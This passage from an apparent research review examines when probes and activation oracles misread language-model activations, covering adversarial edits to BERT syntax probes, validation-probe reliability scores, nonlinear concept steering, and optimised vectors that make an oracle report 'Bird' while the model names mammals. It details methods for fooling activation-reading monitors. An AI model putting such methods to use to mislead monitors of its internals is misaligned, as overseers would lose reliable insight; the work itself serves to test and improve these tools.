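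Tucker and colleagues treat an edit that changes the probe's output but not the model's as evidence that the two are misaligned. If the model uses the syntax that the probe reads, then an edit large enough to change the probe's parse should also change the features that later layers use, and therefore the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the edit has changed something that only the probe responds to. They raise the possibility that the probe has learned to parse sentences itself instead of reading off the model's parse. The ambiguous sentences matter to this argument because they always give a model that uses syntax a second correct output to switch to. They did not look for missed effects, where an edit changes the model's output but not the probe's, and suggested this for future work.

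### Redundant copies

A year later, the same three researchers and two new co-authors overturned the result for question answering in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022). They reasoned that an activation might contain the same syntactic information twice. A probe needs only one copy, so it may use the second while the model's later layers use the first. An edit against the probe then changes only the second copy, and the model's answer stays the same even though the model uses syntax.

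They tested for such redundancy by splitting each 768-number activation in half and estimating how much information each half carried about the words' depth in the parse tree. In the question-answering model, the first half carried 2.7 nats (a unit of information), and the second half and the whole activation each carried 2.8, so either half was nearly as informative as both together.

To fix this, they trained probes with dropout, which sets a random part of the input to zero on every training batch, so a probe can't rely on a single copy of the information. They switched dropout off for the edits, which then spread over all the informative parts of the activation. On three sets of ambiguous questions, the model's answers shifted with the edited parse. For the depth probes, every dropout rate they tried gave a larger effect than no dropout. The new study used a smaller BERT than the earlier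 one, so it was not an exact replication, but ordinary probes again gave noisy or small effects. Dropout also made the probes worse at parsing, so selecting probes by accuracy would have favored the ones less useful for editing.

The dropout result refutes the claim that the question-answering model does not use syntax, but it does not show that the ordinary probes are reliable. If redundancy is the explanation, those probes detect a copy of the syntactic information that the model does not use. Editing that copy changes the probes' output while the model continues to use the old parse, so the probes still give a false reading of what the model uses.

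The same study also found no effect in two models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, but this result is harder to interpret. Both models answered "yes" to every ambiguous prompt before and after the edits, and no edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1%. In another test, the researchers inserted the correct parse. One model was already 99% accurate and had almost no room to improve. The other did not improve from 50%, which is better evidence that it does not use syntax.

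Edits against probes can also work outside language. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to tell animals from vehicles from an image classifier's activations, then edited each activation until the probe gave the correct answer. With a linear probe, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 51% to 53%, and to 54% with dropout.

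### Bounded edits: FGSM and PGD

An edit without a limit can damage much more than its target. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, make this objection to the 2021 method and borrow two bounded attacks from research on image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

h′ = h − ε·sign(∇_h L(f(h), y′)),

where y′ is the answer wanted from the probe. Each number in the activation moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

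h_{t+1} = Π(h_t − α·sign(∇_h L(f(h_t), y′))).

After each step of size α, the projection Π moves any number more than ε from its starting value back to a distance of ε. (The published formulas have a plus sign, but the accompanying text describes lowering the loss, which needs a minus.) Against the toy bird probe, FGSM with ε = 2 moves the cooking passage from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which raises the reading from 0.05 to 0.73.

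Davies and colleagues used ε = 0.1, with 40 steps of size 0.01 for PGD. Smaller bounds changed only a few predictions. At ε = 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage, so an effect at that bound would be weak evidence about the property under study.

Davies and colleagues applied the edits to the final layer of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model. The prompts tested 14 relations between words, such as "is a" and "part of", and each relation had its own probe. A competent model should change its answer when an edit removes the relation the prompt tests, and keep its answer when an edit removes any of the other 13. BERT scored 0.381 out of 1 and RoBERTa scored 0.334. A model that changed all its answers after every edit would score 1/14, or 0.071, so the researchers describe both models as partly competent.

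A model that never changed an answer would score 13/14, or 0.929. BERT averaged 0.381, so edits aimed at irrelevant relations must have replaced between 59% and 67% of its top predictions. Davies and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on spurious associations between words, but general damage from the edits would produce the same scores.

### Edits that wreck the output

Researchers can test edits more precisely on a model trained only on arithmetic, because they can work out exactly what a successful edit should do. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113). The model could compute a² and −b² and add them, or it could multiply a + b by a − b.

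Several methods showed that the model uses the squares. Probes decoded a² and −b² with 100% accuracy, and a + b and a − b with at most 1%. Disabling the weights that compute a² cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that represents one of the squares with values from another input, the model gave the predicted new answer 98% to 99% of the time.

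Gradient edits against the probes failed to change the same model's answers as predicted. Suppose a = 10 and b = 3, so the answer is 100 − 9 = 91. An edit that changes a² from 100 to 64 should change the answer to 55. The edits changed the probes' outputs for a² and −b² every time, but the model gave the predicted answer in about 1% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among 113 numbers. The edits also changed the outputs of the linear probes for a + b and a − b every time, even though those probes had decoded almost nothing, so changing a probe's output is not evidence that the probe measures anything.

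In a second task with three input numbers, Lepori and colleagues also recorded how often the model kept its original answer. It kept that answer in only 1.8% to 2.5% of cases and gave the predicted new answer in 1.5% to 3.0%, so after the edits it almost always gave some other answer. This happened even when the edited variable was one the task did not need, where a clean edit would not have changed the answer. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the edits act as adversarial examples to the probe and are not useful for finding out which variables the model uses. Their step size of 0.1, a thousand times that of the 2021 study, may have made the damage worse.

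These edits count as false readings under the definition used so far, because behaviour did not move towards the probe's output value. They are weak examples because behaviour still changed. The behaviour loss in the joint search is meant to exclude such cases.

### Checking an edit with a second probe

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this kind of damage with validation probes, which are trained on separate data from the probes used to make the edits. BERT had to choose a verb for sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the choice between "locks" and "lock" should depend on the grammatical number of the subject (boy) and not on that of the nearer noun (keys). The edits targeted the subject's number. One validation probe read the subject's number and another read the nearer noun's. Because a probe for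 one noun can pick up the other if the two tend to agree, the researchers trained the validation probes on sentences selected so that the two numbers were unrelated.

They defined three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Completeness is 1 − δ(P_after, P_target), where δ is the total variation distance between the validation probe's probabilities after the edit and the intended ones. For a property with two values, this is the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended value.
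- Selectivity is 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m, computed for a property that the edit should not touch. Here m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S).

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and afterwards the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, so completeness is 0.8. The edit also lowers the probability that the nearer noun is plural from 0.9 to 0.6. That is a distance of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67, and reliability is 0.73. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability are near 0.

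Canby and colleagues compared three gradient attacks with three linear methods. AlterRep pushes an activation across the boundaries of several linear classifiers. INLP and RLACE remove the directions that predict the property, without putting a new value in its place. These are the results in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
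|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | gradient | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | gradient | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| AlterRep | linear, sets a new value | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| INLP | linear, removes the property | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | linear, removes the property | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

All three gradient attacks were more reliable than the linear methods in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. This is probably because the information has to be linearly separable in the final layer to produce the output, so a nonlinear attack there gains little and disturbs more. FGSM and PGD achieved the best balance of completeness and selectivity in any layer when applied to layer 4.

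General damage probably explains a good part of the changed answers in the earlier 14-relation experiment too. Both studies edited BERT's final layer, with a bound of 0.1 in the earlier one and 0.112 in this one. In this study, using FGSM to edit the subject's number left a selectivity of only 0.40 for a neighbouring noun.

The gradient attacks changed BERT's behaviour less readily than they changed the validation probes' outputs. Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. AlterRep removed nearly all of that accuracy at most settings. The gradient attacks could do the same only when ε was raised above its most reliable value, which made them even less selective. Part of their effect on behaviour may therefore have come from damage to other properties.

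Validation probes test only the properties they were trained to detect, and their training data, too, contains no edited activations. Canby and colleagues suggest that this lack of edited activations explains why removal methods score poorly on completeness. The plural of "the boy" has a real activation, but every English noun has number, so a validation probe has no training examples of a noun's activation without it.

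### A perfect probe score with a growing error

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) shows how much a probe can fail to detect even when an edit reaches its target. The method trains an encoder to remove a concept from an activation and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the remainder and a concept label. Changing the label produces a steered activation. On BERT activations of short biographies, the erasure cut a nonlinear probe's accuracy for gender to about 56%, close to chance, while a probe for profession stayed at about 74%. The best earlier method kept profession accuracy at 61% for the same level of erasure.

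To measure steering exactly, they ran a simulation without a language model. They generated each 16-number activation from three hidden numbers and a concept with four possible values, so they could calculate the correct activation for any change of concept. They also varied how strongly the concept depended on one of the hidden numbers. A frozen probe found the new concept in 100% of the steered activations at every setting, but the mean squared error against the correct activation rose from 0.011 to 0.206 over the same range. Leaving the activations unchanged would have given an error of about 1.53, so steering helped throughout. The probe's accuracy did not reflect the growing error in the rest of the activation.

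At the strongest setting, one hidden number fully determines the concept. Changing the concept while keeping that number fixed therefore produces a combination that never occurs in the data, so even the correct answer lies outside the normal range of activations.

Simai and colleagues also steered a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B, away from toxic text. A frozen probe classified 92.9% of the converted toxic activations as non-toxic, up from 14.6% without steering, while the accuracy of a topic probe fell only from 52.0% to 44.8%. However, the text the model generated from such converted activations was unusable. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the unmodified model finds a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the activations without changing the concept also ruined the text, although it barely changed either probe's results. Reconstruction errors build up from one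 generated token to the next, so each activation may have been only slightly wrong.

Adding only the difference between two decoder outputs, one for each concept label, to the original activation avoids most of this error. This gave a perplexity of 3.81, but the frozen probe accepted only 71.3% of the conversions.

### What a change in the probe alone shows

An edit can change a probe's answer without changing the model's output to match. If the output collapses, as in the arithmetic model, the edit has disturbed something the model uses, and we can conclude little about the probe. The probe for a² was reading a variable that the model does use. Random edits of the same length are a useful comparison. If they do as much damage, the collapse has nothing to do with the concept.

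If an edit changes the probe's prediction but not the model's output, the later layers treat the original and edited activations as equivalent on that input. This counts against the probe if the output could have changed, which it could not in the models that answered "yes" to everything. The output can also stay the same because later layers restore the property by copying it from unedited tokens. Davies and colleagues avoid this by editing the final layer, where BERT's prediction depends only on the activation of the blanked-out word.

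A positive control helps distinguish a bad edit from an unused concept. In the arithmetic model, substituting values from another input changed the answer as predicted, so the model used the squares and the gradient edits were faulty. Without such a control, an unchanged output may mean that the model ignores the concept or that it uses another copy of it. In both cases the probe fails to read what drives the output, but only in the second would it be wrong to conclude that the model does not use the concept.

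If an edit changes the first probe's output but not a validation probe's, it has probably exploited a quirk of the first probe. If both probes' outputs change but the model's output does not, the probes may be reading the same copy of the concept, one the model does not use. This is quite likely when the probes were trained on similar data.

The probe's failure on an edited activation does not show whether it makes mistakes on real text. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ always rise and fall together in ordinary passages. Then the toy probe, which reads only h₁, is never wrong about those passages. It fails on the edited activation (3, 1) because the edit removes the correlation. The edit shows that the probe tracks something correlated with the quantity the model uses, but it does not measure the error rate on ordinary text, which may never produce such an activation.

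The size of an edit is a poor measure of how far it moves an activation outside the normal range. Suppose h₁ has a standard deviation of 5 across ordinary text and h₂ has one of 0.1. Changing either by 1 satisfies the same bound ε, but the change is 0.2 standard deviations for h₁ and 10 for h₂. Correlations also matter, since the combination (3, 1) can be abnormal even if 3 and 1 are each common. It is better to compare the edited activation with that of a real counterpart, where one exists, such as the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy". If the edited activation is about as close to real plural activations as they are to one another, there is much less reason to think it is merely abnormal.

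The most convincing evidence against a probe would be an edit that stays this close to real activations and flips the probe at a bound well below the one at which random edits begin to disturb the output. The same model would also need a positive control that changes its answer. None of the BERT studies reports all of these measurements for the same edit.

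## Vectors optimised to convince an activation oracle

Each BERT probe performed a single task, such as predicting a parse. An activation oracle uses a whole language model to answer any question about an activation in words, which gives a gradient search much more to exploit. In December 2025, *Dreaming Vectors* described a search for vectors that would make an oracle answer "Bird" when asked which animals the model was thinking about. One of these vectors also made the model name five birds when asked for five animals. Another produced the same confident answer from the oracle, but the model named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion.

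### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues make an oracle out of the same model whose activations it will read. They freeze a chat model, attach a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) and train only the adapter. Each training example consists of activations from the original model, a question and the correct answer. The million or so examples come from three tasks:

- 600,000 ask for the words just before or just after a stretch of web text or chat, given up to 50 activations from that stretch.
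- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true or whether a passage is about a man.
- 64,000 are questions about a system prompt, the instructions that set an assistant's persona, given activations from a conversation held under those instructions.

The correct answers in an oracle's training data depend on the text or the instructions, not on what the model's later layers do with the activation. Training therefore rewards the oracle for decoding information whether or not the model uses it, so an oracle, like a probe, can report information that the model does not use.

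The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder per activation (Karvonen and colleagues use a question mark) and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the activation at each placeholder becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the vector under study. An earlier method replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at this layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding. The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, differences between activations and sparse autoencoder features without any adjustment for their lengths.

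They trained oracles for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The main tests used models fine-tuned to keep a secret, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from unmodified models. In the Taboo test, a Gemma model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In a second test, it identified a hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. In a third, it identified the gender that a model had learned to assume for its user in about 97% of cases. In the fourth, the oracle received the differences between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its original. An automated auditor used the oracle's answers to work out the subject of the fine-tuning, and the oracle tied with the best earlier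 internal method. In three of the four tests, the oracle matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only prompt the model.

The oracles did worse on models that Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned on invented biographies. Given only the activations for a person's name, the open-weight oracles got about 14% of the person's attributes right. The researchers also note that the oracle often answers with little evidence because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

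### Direction without length

The injection formula divides v by its own length, so the oracle receives only its direction. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) makes the same point. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2). Then h′ = (3, 4) + 5·(0, 1) = (3, 9). A vector a hundred times longer, (0, 200), gives the same result. The sign still matters, since (0, −2) gives (3, −1).

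Steering depends on a vector's length, so one kind of false reading is trivial to produce. If we shrink any vector that steers a model towards birds to a thousandth of its length, the oracle still answers "Bird", but the model writes almost exactly what it would have written without the vector. This does not show that the oracle reads the wrong direction. Any claim that an oracle has given a false reading therefore needs to state the steering strength, ideally one at which other vectors of the same length change the text.

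When the oracle reads a real activation, it can detect an added vector's strength indirectly, because adding the vector changes the activation's direction. If the two are at right angles and the vector is a tenth as long as the activation, the sum points about 6° away from the original activation. If they are equally long, it points 45° away. The oracle can't detect strength this way when it is shown only the vector.

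### The two losses

*Dreaming Vectors* used the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released for Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the author wrote a question and chose a one-word target answer. The search started from random noise and took 150 steps with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. More steps did not help.

The first loss ignores the model's behaviour:

L(v) = max(0, L_oracle(v) − τ) + λ_mag(‖v‖ − 1)².

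L_oracle is the negative log probability that the oracle gives to the target word. With τ = 0.01, the first term reaches zero once that probability exceeds e^(−0.01), or about 99%. The second term, with λ_mag = 5, keeps the vector's length near 1. It dates from an attempt to find the shortest vector that would convince the oracle. No such vector exists, because the oracle's reading is the same at every length, but the term remained for numerical stability. Because length doesn't affect the reading, the gradient of L_oracle is always at right angles to v, so it can change the vector's direction but gives no guidance about its length.

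The second loss adds a term for the effect on the model:

L(v) = max(0, L_oracle(v) − τ) + λ_mse·L_mse(v) + λ_mag(‖v‖ − 1)²,

L_mse(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖h_steered(pᵢ) − h_unsteered(pᵢ)‖².

Here p₁ to p_N are neutral prompts written by Claude, and h is the activation at layer 40, which the author treats as the last layer although the model has 42. To steer the model, the author scaled the vector to length 300 and added it at layer 21. Among the vectors that passed the oracle's 99% threshold, the author kept the one with the lowest L_mse. This section calls vectors optimised with the first loss "ordinary" and those optimised with the second "constrained".

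With λ_mse = 1, the behaviour term outweighs the reading term. For birds, L_mse was 52 for the ordinary vector and about 1.5 for the constrained one, a difference of about 50 in the loss. Raising the oracle's probability from 1% to 99% lowers the loss by only 4.6. Without the selection rule, the search could therefore settle on a harmless vector that does not convince the oracle.

Unlike the KL divergence, L_mse weights every direction in the late activations equally, so it penalises changes that don't affect the output as heavily as changes that do. It also favours vectors that the intervening layers cancel, since a vector of length 300 added at layer 21 would otherwise still be present at layer 40. The search would reject a vector that survived to layer 40 without affecting any words, even though it would be an equally good false reading.

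### The bird vectors

The author asked the oracle which group of animals the model was thinking about, with "Bird" as the target. Both vectors passed the 99% threshold. To test behaviour, the author asked the model to name five animals.

| Vector | Strength | L_mse | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger, penguin |
| Ordinary | 300 | 52 | sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal, wren |
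| Constrained | 300 | about 1.5 | dog, cat, elephant, giraffe, lion |
| Constrained | 500 | not given | dog, cat, elephant, lion, giraffe |
| Constrained | 1,000 | not given | no list, only a repeated phrase about animals kept as pets |

The author ran this example three times and saw the same pattern each time.

The ordinary vector is evidence in the oracle's favour. The search that produced it used no examples of birds and no information about the model's output, yet the vector made the model fill the list with birds. Random directions rarely steer a model towards anything in particular, so the oracle's answer must depend at least partly on directions that also affect the model's output.

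The oracle's reading of the constrained vector is false, and the scaling check that exposed hidden effects in the medical-advice experiment did not change this result. When the author raised the vector's strength to more than three times the value used in the search, the text became incoherent before any bird appeared.

The L_mse values are squares, so the constrained vector moved the late activations about a sixth as far as the ordinary one. If the values are averages over the 3,584 numbers in each activation, as the name "mean squared error" suggests, the distances are about 73 and 430. If they are sums, as in the printed formula, the distances are about 1.2 and 7. Either way, if the search steered and measured the same tokens, the layers in between must have removed most of the constrained vector, which started with length 300.

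The model's answer did change with the constrained vector. A dog, a cat and a lion replaced the penguin and two other animals in the unsteered list, and at strength 1,000 the model wrote about pets. This may be chance, since there is only one answer per strength, but the vector may also carry some content about familiar animals. That content could be enough to make the oracle answer "Bird". The oracle's question asks for one word and is worded as if the model is thinking about some group of animals, so only a handful of answers fit and the vector need only influence the choice between them.

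Asking the oracle the same question without a vector, and with random vectors, would show how likely it is to answer "Bird" by default. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) recommends the no-vector control for every evaluation of an oracle. Asking a second question about the same vector, such as whether the text is about animals, would show whether the oracle's answer depends on the wording.

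### Other concepts

No other concept gave such a clear separation. The author tried only a few constrained vectors, and outside the bird example they did not reliably remove the effect. They more often seemed to produce incoherent text with no sign of the concept, though the author did not count these cases. The remaining results therefore come from the ordinary search, which tests only whether a vector that convinces the oracle also steers the model. The author estimates that it did in about 40% of attempts.

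With the gender vector, the oracle answered "man" when asked for the user's gender, but the vector steered the model consistently towards men's clothing only when it was subtracted. The test prompt asked for five articles of clothing to wear at "my wedding". Without steering, the model suggested a wedding dress, a veil, shoes, jewelry and a garter. Adding the vector gave a tuxedo, a suit and three kinds of dress, while subtracting it gave a shirt, a jacket, trousers, shoes and a tie.

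The author suggests that the oracle may detect a gender signal without distinguishing its sign, in which case the search would find either sign at random. Showing the reversed vector to the oracle would test this. If the oracle again answered "man", that would support the author's guess. If it answered "woman", the reversed vector would move behaviour towards one gender while the oracle reported the other, which would be a missed effect found without searching for one. The original vector would be a doubtful example of a false reading, since it did add a tuxedo and a suit to a list that had no men's clothes.

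Another search for a vector that would make the oracle answer "man" produced the Dutch vector mentioned earlier, which made the model list a shirt, a suit and a coat in Dutch. The vector changed the clothes as intended, but the loss did not penalise other effects. Because the oracle was asked about the user's gender, its answer was correct but left out the change of language.

In the sycophancy example, a user told the model that 2 + 2 = 5 and that history should be rewritten, then asked whether it agreed. The unsteered model politely refused to agree. With the vector added, it said that it could neither agree nor disagree, praised the user for thinking critically and suggested exploring why 2 + 2 should equal 5. With the vector subtracted, it called 2 + 2 = 5 a mathematical falsehood. Such effects appeared in about 30% of attempts. A vector for fascism made the model discuss arguments for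 and against a dictator, which it had declined to do without steering. This could equally reflect a weaker tendency to refuse or a change of ideology, so it is poor evidence that the vector represents fascism.

Several concepts failed:

- With "Owl" as the target, the list of animals never changed in the intended way, apart from one run in which a bird appeared.
- With "Business" as the target, the model's articles became no more about business, although Karvonen and colleagues had reported that oracles can classify the topics of news stories.
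- With "Communist" as the target, most of the answers looked like noise, with slightly more mention of healthcare and inequality.
- A multiple-choice question whose correct letter meant "speaking Dutch and thinking about birds" produced a vector with almost no effect, perhaps because of the same problem with answer letters as in Poser.

The author explains the owl failure by suggesting that the oracle has probably not learned the concept. Even so, if the oracle gave "Owl" a probability above 99% and the text stayed fluent, the vector produced a false reading, even though the search had no term that penalised an effect on behaviour. The same applies to business. The post gives no oracle probabilities for these failures, so some of the searches may never have reached a high probability. Recording the oracle's probability and the fluency of the text for every run would turn the 40% estimate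 into an estimate of how often an unconstrained search finds false readings.

The author also built contrastive vectors for the same concepts from pairs of texts written by Claude. Nearly all the optimised vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the matching contrastive vector, apart from a value of 0.08 for gender that varied between runs. For birds, the largest coordinates of the two vectors did not overlap. The oracle still favoured the target concept when given the contrastive vectors, at least when the author compared the probabilities of only the listed answers. The oracle thus gives the same report for nearly perpendicular vectors, though part of the difference between the vectors may be noise left over from the random start.

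### How far the bird result reaches

A single reproducible case is enough to show that an activation oracle can give a concept more than 99% probability for a vector that does not steer the model towards that concept in the test used. It does not show how often this happens, either for vectors in general or for those optimised to convince the oracle. The author spent about 20 hours on the project and chose the most interesting examples to present. AI tools wrote nearly all the code, which the author checked line by line and compared with the code released by Karvonen and colleagues.

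The lack of automated judging matters little for birds, because anyone can count them in a list of five animals. It matters much more for sycophancy, where the author had to decide which replies counted, and for the 30% and 40% estimates, which come from the author's impressions. A judge that did not know which vector produced each answer would make these figures usable.

The small number of prompts is a more serious weakness, because a false reading requires evidence that an effect is absent. The request for five animals was a good choice because birds are a natural answer and appeared in the unsteered list, so a push towards them could have shown up in the output. However, the post gives results for only this prompt. The vector might still add birds to a story set in a garden, or change how the model answers a question about feathers. Until someone tries a range of such prompts with many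 samples each, the result shows a false reading only for lists of animals, not that the vector has nothing to do with birds in the model.

Torrielli and colleagues describe an oracle as a steered model, because the injection formula, like steering, adds a vector to a language model's activations and changes the answer. A search that raises the probability of "Bird" may therefore find a vector that makes any version of Gemma say "bird", without the oracle interpreting the vector as it was trained to do. Because the oracle and the model share all their weights except the adapter, this could explain why the ordinary vector works in both. The author considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, because early and middle layers represent concepts very differently, but did not test it.

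This doubt weakens the positive results more than it weakens the false reading. If shared weights explain the agreement between oracle and model, the lists of birds are poor evidence that the oracle reads activations correctly. The constrained vector would still have produced a wrong report, and shared weights would help explain why, since the vector would push the oracle towards a word in its early layers but have no comparable effect when added halfway through the model. But the error might then be specific to this oracle. One check is to inject the vector in the same way into Gemma without the adapter, which Karvonen and colleagues use as a baseline. If the plain model also answers "Bird", the oracle's training is not needed to explain the reading. An oracle built from a different model would be a more independent test, though it would first have to learn to read Gemma's activations.

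The last limit is that the oracle received the vector alone, while the model received an ordinary activation with 300 times the vector added. Someone auditing the steered model would normally give the oracle that sum, which also contains everything else the activation represents, but *Dreaming Vectors* does not include this test. If the oracle answered "mammals" when given the steered activations, it would be right about the model's behaviour, and its error would be limited to vectors shown alone. If it still answered "Bird", the error would also occur when oracles are used in the usual way. The test would require only the activations from the run that produced the dog and the cat, without a new search.

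Oracles can detect a steering vector in a model's activations even when it is too weak to show in the text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes a model steered with a vector for pirates. At a coefficient of 0.15 the text hardly changed, and a language model that read only the text did not detect the steering. The oracle, given the activations, described the model as contemplating the sea. At 0.5 the model greeted the user as "matey". Someone who tested only at 0.15 would have mistaken the oracle's correct detection for a false reading. The constrained bird vector is a better example of a false reading because birds did not appear at any strength below the point where the text broke down.

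Showing an oracle a vector alone is also a legitimate use. Karvonen and colleagues designed oracles to accept differences between activations, and used such differences in their test on the subjects of fine-tuning. A contrastive vector is also a difference between activations. *Dreaming Vectors* used an oracle in the same way as a researcher who asks one what a steering vector represents, so the bird result applies directly to that researcher's question.

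The settings in *Dreaming Vectors* may have made the oracle easier to mislead. It injected one vector at one placeholder, but Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles invent fewer details as they receive activations from more positions. They also found that multiplying the injected vector by a larger constant raised their score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. Torrielli and colleagues tested the same Gemma oracle on secret words at the three depths used in its training and found it most accurate at layer 10, not at layer 21. A false reading that disappeared at another layer or injection strength would be much less concerning than one that persisted.

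Measures of confidence would not flag the bird vector. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept the question only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy was 94.3% on the questions they kept, compared with 46.6% without the filter, but they discarded about four-fifths of the questions. The oracle gives the target more than 99% probability for the constrained bird vector, so ten samples would almost always agree. The filter works on ordinary activations because wrong answers there tend to vary, but the search removes that variation by maximising the probability of one chosen answer.

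### The search for a missed effect

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the reverse search that *Dreaming Vectors* proposed, which would start from a contrastive vector and look for a missed effect. The bird result also appears to have no published independent replication. Bauer and colleagues' oracle benchmark covers invented details, vague answers and secret words, among other things, but contains no optimised vectors.

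In the closest later work, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) varied the oracle's training data instead of searching for vectors. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word without saying it, then trained a new oracle on each copy's activations. In the condition with the largest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret. Linear probes could still find the word in the failing oracles' activations, so the information had reached the oracles but was missing from their answers.

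When a copy was giving hints, its secret word affected what it wrote, so the oracle failed to report a concept that was influencing the output. The figures also cover prompts on unrelated subjects, where the word may have been present without being used. In both cases the failure came from how the oracles were trained. This shows that an oracle can omit a concept that it has the information to report, but it doesn't show whether a small change to a vector could make a normally trained oracle do the same.

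The reverse search needs more than the change of sign that the post suggests. Lowering log q, where q is the probability of "Bird", has no end point, since log q keeps falling as q approaches zero. The missed-effect loss described earlier avoids this, and its behaviour term protects the steering effect. For birds, a full experiment could run as follows:

1. Build a contrastive bird vector v₀ for layer 21. Check on many prompts that it makes the model write about birds, and that the oracle answers "Bird" when given the vector alone and when given the steered activations.
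2. Minimise that loss from v₀, keeping v as long as v₀ so that a greater steering strength cannot make up for a worse direction.
3. Measure q over a list of animal groups, not as the probability of a single word. Otherwise the search could succeed by making the oracle say "parrots".
4. Let the steered model write freely on new prompts, and have a judge that cannot see the vector's origin count the birds.
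5. Put new questions to the oracle about both the vector and the steered activations.
6. As a control, add random vectors as long as v − v₀ to v₀, rescale the results and show them to the oracle.

Results from Torrielli and colleagues support the third step. When they scored each of 20 candidate words directly, every oracle was more accurate than with free answers, where generic words such as "secret" had taken probability from the right word. Bersia and Gaintseva counted close associates of the secret word separately from the word itself. In the condition described above, the oracles trained on the same secret gave the word or a close associate 51% of the time, so some of their apparent failures to reveal the secret were only differences in wording.

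Lowering q will probably be easy, since gradient edits readily changed the outputs of the BERT probes. The number of mentions of birds that remain in the text as q falls will be more informative. If the mentions remain and the random changes in the sixth step leave the oracle's answer intact, the search has found an effect that the oracle misses and that depends on a specific direction. If random changes of the same size also stop the oracle from reporting birds, its answers about v₀ were already fragile and the optimisation adds little. If birds disappear from both the text and the oracle's answers in every run, that would be the best evidence so far that an oracle reads the directions the model uses, at least for this concept and near this vector.

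## Why different vectors can have the same effect and different readings

The oracle gave the same answer for both bird vectors, although only one made the model write about birds. Dunefsky's four code vectors pointed in quite different directions but had similar effects on the text. Both results make sense if a model's output responds strongly to only some directions in its activations, while a detector also responds to others.

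### Directions that do not change the output

Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token when the activation is h. For a small change in h,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each token and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the derivative of the token's score with respect to that number.

The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0. Adding one of them to a steering vector v has no first-order effect on the scores, because

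J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv.

Suppose that adding a vector n to a steering vector v does not change its effect on the model, however long n is. A linear detector with weights w gives v a reading of w·v and v + n a reading of w·v + w·n, so the readings differ by w·n. If n is not perpendicular to w, lengthening n can make this difference arbitrarily large.

To find the shortest n that does the job, split w into w_null, the part inside the null space, and a remainder perpendicular to the null space. Only w_null affects w·n. The shortest change that brings the reading of v to zero is

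n = −(w·v) w_null / ‖w_null‖²,

and its length is |w·v| / ‖w_null‖. In the earlier three-number example, J has a single row, g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and w is (1, 0, 0). Then w_null is (0.64, −0.48, 0), with length 0.8, and the missed effect lies 1/0.8 = 1.25 from the start, as before. Dividing w_null by its squared length gives (1, −0.75, 0), which is the false reading.

If w_null is zero, the detector responds only to directions that also change the output, so adding a vector from the null space cannot change its reading. Ordinary probe training gives little reason to expect this, because the labels describe the text, not the model's output. For a nonlinear detector, the same argument holds for small changes to the activations, with the gradient of the detector's reading in place of w.

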